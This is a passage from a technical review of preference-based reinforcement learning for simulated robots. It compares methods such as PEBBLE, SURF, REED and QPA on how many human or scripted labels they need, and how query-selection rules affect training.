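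It is harder to say how far this applies to simulated robots. A grid world is small enough for a computer to work out the best possible return from every square and for a person to see the best route, but few people know the best way for a half-fallen hopper to recover. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is less realistic when labellers lack expertise. Regret also takes a lot of computation for a robot, because the best possible return depends on the reward that the model is still learning.

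If people do judge by regret, however, scripted teachers differ from them in a way that added noise cannot reproduce. The B-Pref teachers would all treat clips A and B as equally good. If a person reliably preferred A, those labels would look inconsistent under a reward model that only adds up rewards, and learning from the person would seem to take more labels than learning from the script.

People's expectations about what happens after a clip ends may also depend on how capable they think the robot is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), on reinforcement learning from human feedback, reports a human study in which beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected preferences, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. In its synthetic experiments, labels were often less useful when labellers assumed the agent would act optimally. Adding a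 few sentences to the instructions about what the robot can do might therefore improve the labels at almost no cost.

### Labellers who want different things

Human labellers may have different goals, but a scripted teacher with random mistakes represents people who share one goal and sometimes choose wrongly. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a fast hopper, 40% prefer a steady one, and every query sets speed against steadiness. If one reward model learns from all the answers together, the minority's answers look like a 40% error rate. By the earlier formula, each answer would then carry only 0.03 bits, even though nobody made a mistake. More labels would not help the minority, because they would only make the model's estimate of the majority's preference more precise.

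Several papers from 2026 try to separate differences in labellers' goals from noise in their answers. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) do this in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* without knowing who gave which answer. Their method turns each recording into a list of numbers, subtracts the rejected recording's list from the preferred one's, and looks for the main directions in which these differences vary. A new user's answers to a few queries then determine how much weight each direction gets. The researchers test the method on simulated tasks with several built-in rewards, including a driving task with separate rewards for speed, keeping to the right-hand lane and collisions.

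In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) sort users into a few groups and train one policy for each. All 30 users are scripts. Each hopper user, for example, gives different weights to energy efficiency, posture and a regular gait, and marks 50 clips as good or bad. Three or five shared policies generally satisfied the users' preferences better than one policy for everyone or a separate policy for each user. With so few labels per user, individual reward models were unreliable, and pooling similar users gave each model more data. The advantage largely remained when the researchers added B-Pref-style errors that changed 16% or 28% of the labels.

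A policy may fail even when its reward model is accurate. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained policies for 12 or 100 scripted users, many of whom wanted a robot to move at a particular speed. For a user who wanted the half-cheetah to run at a speed of 5, ordinary training left satisfaction at 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with 3.2 million simulation steps instead of the usual 1.2 million. More labels would hardly have helped, because the policy could not find the behaviour that the reward model scored highly. Kim and Choi got better results by starting from policies already trained for other users. With 100 users and varied target speeds for the half-cheetah, average satisfaction was 0.51, compared with 0.35 for the best alternative.

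Their method did about as well with B-Pref noise, scoring 0.52 in the same experiment. This is weak evidence of how many labels noisy users would have to give, because Kim and Choi trained every reward model until it predicted the correct answer for at least 90% of new pairs. Both *To Go Far, Go Together* and the study by Kim and colleagues leave tests with real users to future work. A figure such as 50 labels per user therefore applies only to scripted users whose preferences combine three features that the researchers chose.

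## How can training get more out of each label?

The main way to get more out of each label is to use simulated experience that nobody has labelled, since it takes almost no human time to produce. The algorithm PEBBLE has the robot explore before the first query, and rescores all past experience whenever new labels change the reward model. Later methods also train the reward model on unlabelled clips or on data from earlier tasks. Their developers report needing 6 to 20 times fewer labels than PEBBLE, but nearly all of these figures come from tests with scripted teachers, and some overstate the reduction.

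### Exploring before the first query

Comparing two clips of a robot twitching on the floor teaches the reward model little about walking, yet a quarter of the labels in the 2017 experiments went to clips like these. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, instead let the robot explore for 10,000 steps, or about ten episodes, before anyone answers a query. During this phase its reward comes from a formula that favours unfamiliar states:

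exploration reward = ln(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour)

The neighbours are the states in the *replay buffer*, the store of the robot's past experience, and k is a fixed whole number. The reward is ln 0.1 = −2.3 if the k-th nearest neighbour is 0.1 away, and ln 2 = 0.7 if it is 2 away. The robot therefore gets the most reward for reaching postures and speeds it has rarely reached before. Each visit to a state adds a neighbour there, which lowers the reward for coming back.

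The average of these logarithms over all visited states is a rough estimate of *entropy*, which measures how widely the states are spread out. The robot does not learn a particular task in this phase, but the first clips that people compare show a much wider range of movements.

### Rescoring old experience

Christiano and colleagues trained their policies with *on-policy* algorithms, which learn only from fresh rollouts of the current policy and then discard them. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an *off-policy* algorithm that keeps learning from old rollouts in a replay buffer. This takes less simulation, but when the reward is learned, the predicted rewards in the buffer go out of date. If an early reward model gave 0.8 to a step in which the walker lunges forward, and later labels lowered this to −0.2 because lunges end in falls, SAC would still be learning from the stored 0.8.

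Each time PEBBLE updates its reward model, it recomputes the rewards for all the past experience in its replay buffer. A new human label therefore changes what the policy learns from that experience as well as from new rollouts.

Relabelling adds little computing. On the walker, a budget of 1,400 labels is split into ten sessions of 140 queries, one every 20,000 steps. Relabelling all the stored steps after each session requires about 20,000 + 40,000 + … + 200,000 = 1.1 million predictions from a small network. SAC processes 1,024 stored steps in each policy update, so it processes 1.1 million in about 1,100 updates, a small part of a training run.

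### PEBBLE's results with a scripted teacher

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: a walking two-legged robot, a running cheetah and a walking four-legged robot. With 1,400 labels from a scripted teacher, PEBBLE's policies did as well as policies that SAC trained on the true reward. PrefPPO, an updated version of the 2017 method, did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 labels. Each method was compared with its own underlying algorithm, which is fairer than using one target for both because SAC is stronger than PPO on these tasks.

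The researchers tested the parts of PEBBLE by adding them one at a time on Quadruped, again with 1,400 labels. Relabelling brought a large improvement. Exploration before labelling then made learning faster and the final policy better. Exploration also helped PrefPPO on Quadruped and the walker, so its benefit does not depend on the rest of PEBBLE.

Robot-arm tasks needed far more labels than walking tasks. PEBBLE matched the performance of training on the true reward on six Meta-World arm tasks, using budgets of 2,500 to 50,000 labels. At 4 seconds per label, the 1,400 labels for a walking robot take 1.6 hours, while 50,000 for the arm take 56 hours. Saving labels is therefore much more valuable for the arm than for the walking robots.

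### Fifty labels for a backflip

Lee and colleagues also taught four behaviours themselves by comparing one-second clips, with at most an hour of human time for each experiment:

- A cart learned to swing a pole from 50 queries.
- The Hopper learned to do a backflip from 50 queries.
- The Quadruped learned to wave a front leg from 200 queries. The researchers could also choose which leg it waved.
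- The walker learned to walk on both legs from 200 queries. With the benchmark's hand-written reward, it had achieved the maximum score by walking on one leg.

At 4 seconds per answer, 50 queries take just over 3 minutes and 200 take 13 minutes. The walker is the most useful of these examples because people corrected a fault that the true reward does not penalise, which a scripted teacher answering from that reward could not have done.

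PEBBLE used 50 queries for the backflip and Christiano and colleagues used 900, but this was not a controlled comparison, so we can't conclude that PEBBLE is 18 times as efficient. Nobody ran the 2017 method with 50 queries, and its developers may have used more than they needed. The clips differed in length, and the robots may have differed too, since the 2017 Hopper came from OpenAI Gym and PEBBLE's other locomotion tasks came from the Control Suite. Nobody measured whether the two flips were equally good, and the 2017 robot flipped repeatedly, which is harder than flipping once. In both studies, the labellers had built the system, so neither number shows how many labels an outsider would need.

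### Learning from clips that nobody labelled

The replay buffer contains far more clips than people can compare. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) adds two techniques to PEBBLE and uses these clips to train the reward model as well as the policy.

The first technique is *pseudo-labelling*. The reward model predicts which of two unlabelled clips a person would prefer, and if its confidence exceeds 99% or 99.9%, depending on the task, training treats the prediction as a label. Pseudo-labels require no human time and do not count towards the label budget. The threshold is strict because a wrong pseudo-label trains the reward model to repeat its mistake. By the standard formula, 99% confidence requires a gap of ln 99 ≈ 4.6 between the clips' total predicted rewards.

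It is not obvious why pseudo-labels should help, because a label that the model already predicts with 99% confidence barely changes the model, even when a human provides it. Park and colleagues suggest that pseudo-labels help by making the model more confident about unlabelled clips in general.

The other technique is *temporal cropping*, which takes a shorter stretch from each clip in a pair and keeps the original label. If both clips have 50 steps and the program keeps 45 consecutive steps, there are six possible starting points in each clip and 36 possible pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, so they are worth much less than 36 separate labels. Cropping can also make a label wrong, for example if a person rejected a clip because of a fall in its last few steps and the crop removes the fall.

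With 100 scripted labels on the walker, each technique improved on PEBBLE, and combining them worked best. The advantage was largest with 50 or 100 labels. Each update of the reward model uses four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one, so it processes about five times as many pairs as it would with labelled pairs alone.

The largest saving that Park and colleagues report is on Window Open, a robot-arm task. With 400 labels, SURF matched training on the true reward, while PEBBLE was far behind. Park and colleagues say that PEBBLE needs 2,500 labels, about six times as many. However, 2,500 was the smallest budget in any of PEBBLE's original arm experiments, so PEBBLE could need anywhere between 400 and 2,500, and SURF's saving here is at most about sixfold.

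Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2023), in *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, object that a pseudo-label throws away information, because it reduces the predicted rewards to a simple choice between two clips. They train the reward model on unlabelled experience directly, by adding two terms to its loss:

- The *triplet loss* compares the predicted rewards along an unlabelled clip with those along clips that the teacher has already judged. It pulls them towards the rewards of preferred clips and away from those of rejected clips.
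- The *action-distance loss* concerns the reward model's internal description of each state, a list of numbers. If the robot took 12 steps to get from one state to another in a recent rollout, the squared distance between the two lists should be 12.

The triplet loss assumes that a person would prefer any unlabelled clip, which is plainly false early in training. Under this assumption, an unlabelled clip of a fall would count as good behaviour. The assumption becomes more reasonable as the policy improves, and the ordinary loss from real labels presumably corrects some of the resulting errors.

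Verma and colleagues tested the method with a scripted teacher on two tasks. With 1,000 labels on Quadruped, PEBBLE reached a return of about 400, while the new method came close to the 980 that SAC reached with the true reward. With 10,000 labels on Sweep Into, a robot-arm task, the new method succeeded almost every time, compared with about 75% for SURF, but they took the SURF figure from its paper instead of running SURF. The new method also needs extra computing, including passes over unlabelled clips for both new losses, but they do not report how much.

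### Learning how the robot moves

A reward model normally has to learn from labels both which outcomes people like and which movements lead to them. The replay buffer already shows which movements lead to which outcomes, because it records what happened after every action. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, a separate study from their comparison of human and scripted labels, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) use this record to prepare the reward model before each round of queries.

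The method, which they call REED, works in three steps:

1. The reward model turns the current state and action into a list of numbers, its *representation* of that step.

2. A small extra network uses the representation to predict a similar description of the next state. Training on all the experience in the buffer improves this prediction, without any labels.

3. A final layer turns the representation into a predicted reward, and the labels train the reward model in the usual way.

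Two actions that lead to similar results should then have similar representations. If a person rejects a clip in which the walker falls forwards, the reward model can also predict a lower reward for other movements that end the same way.

According to the abstract, 50 labels match the performance that existing methods reached with 500 on the three locomotion tasks, but the paper's detailed results support this on only one of them. The table gives normalised returns with a perfect scripted teacher, averaged over ten runs. The returns cover the whole course of training, as in the researchers' other study, so slow learning lowers the score.

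| Task and method | 50 labels | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, PEBBLE | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Walker, PEBBLE with REED | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Cheetah, PEBBLE | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Cheetah, PEBBLE with REED | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Quadruped, PEBBLE | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Quadruped, PEBBLE with REED | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

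On Quadruped, PEBBLE needs between 500 and 1,000 labels to match REED's performance with 50, so REED reduces the number of labels needed at least tenfold. The reduction is fourfold to tenfold on the walker and twofold to fourfold on the cheetah. The walker's shortfall (0.66 against 0.74) is small enough to be due to chance, but the cheetah's is probably real.

The saving in labels also shrinks as the policy gets better. On the walker, REED with 500 labels does about as well as PEBBLE with 1,000, only a twofold saving. On the cheetah, the two methods perform almost equally well with 500 labels. REED is therefore most useful for reaching a mediocre policy with few labels.

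These results come from one version of REED, which trains the network to match the description of the next state. Another version trains it to pick the real next state out of a set of candidates. The abstract's best figure, 83% of true-reward performance with 50 labels on Quadruped, comes from this version. An appendix is consistent with that figure, but the main results table gives 31% for the same test.

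Metcalf and colleagues also tested whether any other extra training task would help as much as predicting the next state. They gave the policies camera images instead of joint positions and trained the reward model to recognise altered versions of the same image. On the walker with 500 labels, this raised PEBBLE's score from 0.11 to 0.24, while predicting the next state raised it to 0.57. So learning how the robot moves seems to matter, at least for locomotion.

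The explanation is less convincing for the robot arm. REED needs a reward network that processes states and actions separately at first, and the researchers also tested this network without the next-state prediction. With 2,500 labels on Button Press, PEBBLE scored 0.37, the new network alone 0.58 and full REED 0.49. The ranking was the same on Sweep Into. Most of the benefit on these two tasks may therefore come from the network's structure. The version that matches descriptions also failed on the arm tasks, because successive states look so alike that the network can make perfect predictions by giving every state the same description.

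REED's advantage can also depend on accurate labels. With 500 perfect labels on Quadruped, REED scored 1.10 and PEBBLE scored 0.56. When the scripted teacher reversed one answer in ten, REED scored 0.58, barely above PEBBLE's 0.48. People also make mistakes, so the large saving on Quadruped may not carry over to human labels, which the paper does not test with REED.

The method requires more computing, though Metcalf and colleagues do not say how much. On the locomotion tasks, each update trains the network on stored experience for 20 epochs (passes through the data).

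In the same experiments, three earlier methods scored lower than PEBBLE on the cheetah with 500 labels. PEBBLE scored 0.86, while SURF scored 0.56 and RUNE, which encourages the robot to explore where several reward models disagree, scored 0.61. Meta-Reward-Net, which takes the policy's performance into account when it updates the reward model, scored 0.80. All three beat PEBBLE on Quadruped with the same number of labels, so whether these methods save labels depends on the task.

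The results for PEBBLE itself also vary between laboratories. In experiments by Verma and colleagues, PEBBLE with 1,000 labels on Quadruped reached about 40% of the return that SAC reached with the true reward. Metcalf and colleagues got 86% with the same number of labels, even though their measure includes the early part of training. The two groups may have used different schedules or settings. Part of the improvement that Verma and colleagues report may come from a weak baseline, and multiplying savings from different papers would be a mistake.

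### Reusing a learned reward

Training gets more out of each label if the same reward model can train more than one policy. A researcher might, for example, want to try a larger policy network or replace a policy that failed to learn. To test this, Metcalf and colleagues trained a reward model in the usual way, froze it, and used it to train a new policy from scratch without any further labels.

A new policy trained on a frozen reward model may run into mistakes that the original policy never did, and people can no longer correct them.

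On the walker, the new policies usually did slightly worse than the original policies, which had learned alongside the reward model. Metcalf and colleagues think the reward models had fitted the original policy's experience too closely. On Quadruped, new policies trained with REED's frozen reward models matched the originals when the reward models had learned from 200 labels. With more than 200, they did better than the originals and learned faster than SAC did with the true reward. With PEBBLE's frozen reward models, some new policies did better than the originals and others did worse.

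One possible reason for the good results is that a frozen reward gives the new policy a fixed target from its first step, whereas the original policy spent its early training on rewards from a model that had seen only a few labels.

If this holds for human labels, five policies trained with one reward model would need 500 labels, or 33 minutes of answers, instead of 2.8 hours for five separate sets. However, the labels in these experiments came from a scripted teacher, and the new policies had the same robot and task as the original ones. A different task would normally need a different reward.

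### Starting from earlier tasks

Tasks with different rewards often have something in common. For example, opening a window and opening a drawer both require the robot arm to move towards a handle. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, use data from earlier tasks to give the reward model a better starting point.

Training one reward model on all the earlier tasks at once would not work well, because a clip of the arm opening a drawer is good for one task and useless for another. Hejna and Sadigh use *meta-learning*, which looks for starting weights that can adapt quickly to any of the tasks. The weights w are chosen to minimise

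sum over the earlier tasks of L(w − α × gradient of L(w))

L is the usual loss on one task's labels, and α is the size of a learning step. The formula measures how well the reward model fits each task after one learning step on that task's labels. The starting weights therefore don't need to fit any of the tasks well, as long as a few labels are enough to correct them.

When a new task begins, the reward model starts from these weights. After each round of queries, it returns to them and trains again on all the labels collected so far. This worked better than continuing from the latest weights, probably because early labels describe the behaviour of a poor policy and can change the reward model in ways that are hard to reverse.

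The researchers pretrained the reward model on ten Meta-World tasks and tested it on six others, with a scripted teacher providing the labels. Policies trained with this model succeeded almost every time on nearly all six tasks, using a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest label budget. PEBBLE could not learn a useful policy from so few labels.

The twentyfold figure may be too high, because it compares the new method with the largest budget in the PEBBLE experiments, 50,000 labels for opening a drawer, and Hejna and Sadigh say that PEBBLE needs 25,000 for that task. It may also be too low, because their method did nearly as well on three tasks with half as many labels. Even a twentieth of 50,000 is 2,500 labels, which would take a person 2.8 hours.

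The figure also leaves out the labels for the ten earlier tasks. In these experiments, a program generated those labels from the tasks' true rewards, so they took no human time. But preference learning is most useful for tasks that have no such reward. If people had to label the earlier tasks, and each took 2,500 labels, the smallest of PEBBLE's arm budgets, they would need to give 25,000 labels, or 28 hours of work. If each new task then needed 125 labels instead of 2,500, the labels saved would outnumber those 25,000 only with the eleventh new task.

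Hejna and Sadigh suggest a cheaper source of labels for a laboratory that already has policies for the earlier tasks. For the drawer task, a program could mark clips from the drawer policy as preferred over clips from all the others. Preparing the reward model also takes extra computing, but only once for a family of tasks.

Unlike most researchers in this area, Hejna and Sadigh also tested their method with human users, on two arm tasks and two simpler tasks in which a point or a two-jointed arm had to reach an unknown goal. They consider it reasonable to ask a user for about a hundred answers or fewer. With human labels, their method learned to close a window, while PEBBLE failed completely. Users also found their method's queries on the arm tasks easier to answer, probably because the prepared reward model sends the arm towards objects from the start, so the two clips in a pair look more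 different.

The results for closing a door were less favourable. The earlier tasks had trained the reward model to favour grasping a handle, but the arm can also close a door by slamming into it, and PEBBLE made reasonable progress that way. Hejna and Sadigh give this as an example of how earlier tasks can restrict what the reward model learns, and they expect starting from scratch to work better for a task very unlike the earlier ones.

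## Which clips should people compare, and when?

People should mostly compare clips of the robot's recent behaviour, and keep doing so while the policy is still changing. A method built on this idea matched PEBBLE with 40% to 60% fewer labels on three locomotion tasks, though the labels came from a scripted teacher. The more common approach, picking pairs the reward model is uncertain about, helps on some harder tasks but often does no better than random picking on easier ones.

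Ten episodes of 1,000 steps contain 9,510 different 50-step clips, which make about 45 million pairs. A person may have time to compare only a few hundred.

### What would the best query be?

The best query is the one whose answer improves the policy most. The measure of this is the *expected value of information*:

value of a query = sum over the possible answers of P(answer) × (return of the policy after training on that answer − return of the current policy)

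Suppose the current policy has a return of 600, and a person is equally likely to prefer either clip in a pair. If an answer of A would raise the return to 700 and an answer of B would change nothing, the expected gain in return from the query is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. Another pair might show two ways of falling over, both of which the robot has stopped doing. The answer may be just as hard to predict, and it might improve the reward model, but neither answer would change the policy, so the expected gain is zero.

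Nobody can calculate this value for a simulated robot. As Lee and colleagues explain in the PEBBLE paper, it requires an average over every trajectory the updated policy might produce. Even a rough estimate would mean training one policy for each possible answer to each candidate query. Choosing 700 queries, each from ten candidates with two possible answers, would take 14,000 training runs, or 19 months if each took an hour. The program would also have to estimate the returns using the current reward model, because the true reward is unknown.

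Christiano and colleagues say that queries should ideally be chosen by their expected value of information, but they leave this to future work. They and most later researchers instead look for queries that are likely to change the reward model, which is a different goal but easier to estimate.

### Five selection rules

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues compare five kinds of rule for choosing which pairs of clips to show people. All except the uniform rule begin with a random set of candidate pairs and keep only some of them.

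- **Uniform.** The program picks pairs at random.
- **Disagreement.** Several reward models, usually three, each predict the probability that a person prefers clip A. The program keeps the pairs for which these predictions have the highest variance.
- **Entropy.** The program keeps the pairs for which the predicted probability is closest to 50%.
- **Coverage.** The program joins all the states in both clips into one long list of numbers and measures the distances between these lists. It then picks pairs that are spread out, so that no candidate is far from the nearest chosen pair. For Quadruped, which has 58 numbers per state, a pair of 50-step clips gives a list of 5,800 numbers.
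- **Hybrid.** The program first narrows the candidates down by disagreement or entropy and then applies the coverage rule to those that remain.

The reward models in an ensemble have the same structure but do not learn exactly the same thing. In the 2017 work, each trained on its own random sample of the labels. In later programs, the models start from different random weights.

Disagreement and entropy both measure uncertainty, but they can rank the same pairs differently. The table shows three pairs and the probability that each of three reward models assigns to clip A being preferred. Entropy is calculated from the average of the three probabilities.

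| Pair | Predictions | Average | Entropy (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.107 |
| Close | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Clear | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0 |

The conflicting pair and the close pair are equally good queries when ranked by entropy, but only the conflicting pair is worth asking about when ranked by disagreement. The models may have learned different rules from the same labels, with one rewarding speed, another rewarding height, and the third weighting them equally. A person's answer would help show which rule is wrong. All three models predict a near tie for the close pair, and they may be right. If so, a person forced to choose between the clips would pick almost at random.

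However, three networks trained on much the same labels can make the same mistake, and the variance between their predictions is then low where a label would be most useful. Christiano and colleagues call choosing clips by disagreement "a crude approximation".

This way of choosing queries at least takes little computation. It involved drawing ten candidate pairs for each pair that a person saw, so choosing one query took at most 10 × 2 clips × 60 steps × 3 models = 3,600 predictions from small networks.

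### Do uncertain pairs make better queries?

The evidence on whether to choose clips on which the reward predictors disagree is mixed, and all of it comes from scripted teachers. Christiano and colleagues compared this method with choosing clips at random, using 700 labels per run and five runs on each robot task. They report that choosing by disagreement made the results worse on some tasks.

In the PEBBLE experiments, Lee and colleagues compared uniform, disagreement and entropy selection with 1,400 labels and ten runs on each locomotion task. The two uncertainty rules, disagreement and entropy, both beat uniform selection on the quadruped, but neither did on the walker or the cheetah. On the robot arm, the choice of rule made little difference for two simple tasks, closing a drawer and opening a window, but the uncertainty rules generally did better on the other four.

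B-Pref tested all five kinds of rule on Quadruped, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 labels. Disagreement and entropy again did best. Coverage did not improve on uniform selection and took longer to compute. These findings weakly confirm the earlier Quadruped result, since the two studies share three authors, an algorithm and a task.

Uncertainty selection may help more on hard tasks because, on easy tasks, random pairs already provide most of the information the reward model needs. Quadruped has 12 motors and the walker has six, so Quadruped can move in more ways and a reward model can be wrong about it in more ways. Both studies compared returns at fixed budgets, so they do not show how many labels the better selection rules would save.

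### Clips of behaviour the robot has abandoned

Hu and colleagues offer another reason for the disappointing results, which they call *query-policy misalignment*. PEBBLE stores old rollouts and draws queries from them. An old clip may be very informative about the reward model but show behaviour the policy no longer produces. On-policy methods such as the 2017 one avoid the problem because they choose only from fresh rollouts.

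Their simplest example is a point that must move across a square from (1, 1) to (10, 10). It can move by up to 1 along each axis per step, so the best route takes nine diagonal steps. The true reward for each step is minus the distance to the goal, and a scripted teacher uses this reward to compare five-step clips. The teacher gives only eight labels in the whole run, one at a time.

Hu and colleagues trained PEBBLE on this task with uniform selection, disagreement selection, and a rule that shows only recent clips. The first query was always random. By the third to fifth queries, the uniform and disagreement rules were mostly choosing clips from parts of the square that the policy no longer visited. The policy trained on recent clips learned much better. Its learned reward did not match the true reward, but it penalised detours more strictly, which helped the point head straight for the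 goal.

This example probably exaggerates the problem, because with only eight labels, each wasted one uses up an eighth of the budget. The researchers therefore also measured, on three walker and cheetah tasks, how likely the current policy was to produce the actions in the queried clips. The likelihood was low with PEBBLE's usual selection and much higher with recent clips.

Their remedy, QPA (query-policy alignment), changes two parts of PEBBLE:

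1. *Recent queries.* The program picks random pairs from a small buffer that holds only the latest rollouts, usually ten. In their PEBBLE runs, the buffer for queries held 100. On the walker, labelling sessions are 20,000 steps apart, so ten rollouts cover half the experience since the last session, while 100 reach back over five sessions.

2. *Hybrid replay.* Half the stored steps that train the policy come from the recent buffer and half come from all past experience. After 500,000 steps, the last ten rollouts make up 2% of the replay buffer. An ordinary training batch of 1,024 steps would contain about 20 of them, while a hybrid batch contains about 520. The policy therefore trains mainly on behaviour that people have just judged. Once labelling ends, training goes back to ordinary replay.

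Choosing recent clips requires only one reward model, because the program does not have to measure disagreement between models. QPA also makes 20 shorter pairs from each labelled pair by cropping the clips, much as SURF does.

### How many labels do recent queries save?

The table shows the final return, out of a possible 1,000, averaged over five runs. Hu and colleagues used a scripted teacher that made no mistakes. SAC trained on the true reward scored 949 on Walker Walk, 812 on Cheetah Run and 660 on Quadruped Run.

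| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 |
| Walker Walk | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 |
| Walker Walk | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 |
| Cheetah Run | 60 | 301 | 379 | 529 |
| Cheetah Run | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 |
| Cheetah Run | 140 | 499 | 591 | 648 |
| Quadruped Run | 600 | 167 | 342 | 404 |
| Quadruped Run | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 |

On Walker Walk, QPA did better with 60 labels than PEBBLE did with 150, so it needed at least 60% fewer labels to match PEBBLE. On Cheetah Run, QPA with 60 labels matched PEBBLE with 100, and on Quadruped Run, QPA with 600 labels did about as well as PEBBLE with 1,000. At 4 seconds per label, QPA saves 6 minutes of labelling on Walker Walk and about 27 minutes on Quadruped Run.

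Not all of this comes from the choice of clips, since QPA also includes hybrid replay and cropping. SURF uses cropping too, and the gap between SURF and QPA is smaller. With 150 labels on the walker it is 32 points, well within the variation between runs. However, when Hu and colleagues added only recent queries to PEBBLE, results improved considerably on the three walker and cheetah tasks. Adding hybrid replay improved the results further, and cropping usually helped.

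The benefit was less clear on the robot arm. With 2,000 or 3,000 labels, QPA succeeded 80%, 65% and 84% of the time on three tasks, compared with 74%, 58% and 80% for PEBBLE. For most of these figures, the standard deviation between runs was about 40 percentage points. Choosing better clips could not make up for having far too few labels. With 5,000 labels, a simulated humanoid learning to stand up scored 79 with QPA and 28 with PEBBLE, compared with 503 with the true reward.

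Hu and colleagues tried QPA with human labels on one task, Cheetah Run. Two people gave 100 labels, and QPA again learned more from these labels than PEBBLE did. The labellers were the researchers, and they could skip difficult pairs without using any of the label budget, so the result does not show how much human time the method saves.

### Does the robot miss anything if people see only recent clips?

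Showing people only recent clips could leave the robot stuck in one behaviour. If the hopper has settled into a shuffle, recent clips show only shuffling, and the labeller never sees a promising jump from an hour earlier.

Hu and colleagues tested this by drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from all past experience and the rest from recent rollouts. Performance on the locomotion tasks fell. They argue that random old clips show high-reward behaviour only by chance, so most of these labels are wasted. They think exploration should be left to the policy. SAC already rewards the policy for varying its actions, and results got worse when they removed this reward.

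The buffer can be too large or too small. On Quadruped Run, the advantage disappeared with a buffer of 50 rollouts. But cutting the buffer from ten to five did not always help, possibly because the clips became too similar to compare usefully. Hu and colleagues used 30 or 60 rollouts for the arm tasks, so the best size seems to depend on the task.

They support their approach with a limit on how badly training can misjudge the current policy:

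average error in estimated value ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

Here ε is the average error in the predicted reward, α is the error that the learning algorithm adds when it estimates future rewards, and γ is the discount on later rewards. All the averages are over steps that the current policy takes. With γ = 0.99, the reward error is multiplied by 100, so an average error of 0.02 per step can make the estimated value wrong by 2. Labels on recent clips reduce ε, and hybrid replay reduces α. But the formula only covers how accurately training values what the robot does now, not whether the robot could do something better.

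*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) derives a limit on the gap between the learned policy and the best possible one. Under simplifying assumptions, this limit depends on how uncertain the reward model is about the states that the best policy would visit. Ideally, then, people would label what a good robot would do, even if the current robot does not do it yet.

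Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so the SURE method uses an estimate of it. After each label, SURE fits a cautious reward model, trains a policy, and treats the states that look most valuable as temporary targets. The next state it selects for labelling is an uncertain one from which the robot could reach those targets. In a navigation example, this avoids labelling uncertain places that are nowhere near a useful route.

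Zhang and colleagues report that SURE performs nearly as well with few labels as with every step labelled. However, each label in their setup is the exact numerical reward for one recorded step, and the recordings are fixed from the start. SURE's label counts therefore cannot be compared with counts of human clip comparisons. The method also trains a new policy after every label, which would be slow for a robot that needs hours of training.

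*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the usual training loop. Its program ranks pairs of clips from the whole replay buffer and picks those with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty. It also learns to predict how the robot moves, and uses this to plan actions that it expects to be either rewarding or informative, so the robot seeks out behaviour that is worth asking people about.

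UBP2 was tested on ten Meta-World arm tasks with a scripted teacher and the label budgets usual in earlier papers. The success rate, averaged over training and over the ten tasks, was 76.1% with the full method and 69.3% without its selection rule. The full method did better on every task, but more than a third of the total gain came from Sweep Into, where success rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Also removing the uncertainty bonuses from planning lowered the average to 62.6%, so planning and selection contributed about equally. The same program with entropy selection almost never opened a door. This conflicts with the PEBBLE results on the harder arm tasks, so a selection rule that works with one algorithm may fail with another.

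The two sets of results can be reconciled, because Hu and colleagues drew their older clips at random, while UBP2 searches old experience for clips that look good. Querying random old clips seems wasteful, but a targeted search may not be. No one has yet compared the two approaches on the same tasks, or tested UBP2's rule with people.

### Are uncertain pairs the hardest to judge?

A scripted teacher can label close pairs as easily as any others, but people probably take longer over them, make more mistakes and skip more queries. Results with scripted teachers could therefore overstate how well uncertainty selection works.

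Entropy selection is the most prone to this problem. It picks pairs with nearly equal predicted rewards, and as the reward model improves, more of these pairs contain equally good clips. Lee and colleagues saw this in B-Pref with the scripted teacher that declares ties. On Quadruped, with 2,000 queries, the uncertainty rules produced more ties than the other rules but still led to higher returns, so the remaining labels, or the ties themselves, must have been unusually informative.

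When the labellers are people, the extra difficulty of uncertain pairs adds to the time each usable label takes. Suppose that random pairs take 4 seconds each and people cannot judge 20% of them, while uncertain pairs take 6 seconds each and people cannot judge 40%. A usable label then takes 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 seconds with random pairs and 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 seconds with uncertain ones. Uncertainty selection would have to more than halve the number of labels needed to save any time. These figures are made up, because none of the studies of selection rules timed people on both kinds of pair.

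Pairs of clips on which the reward models' predictions disagree should be easier to label. The two clips can look completely different, such as a fast crawl and a slow upright walk, and a person with a clear goal can quickly choose between them.

*CLARIFY*, the 2025 method, accounts for difficulty directly by choosing pairs of clips that people can tell apart. To find these pairs, it learns a description of each clip that places clearly distinguishable clips far apart. Its developers report better results than earlier methods, both with error-prone scripted teachers and with human labels, although the policy learns from fixed recordings.

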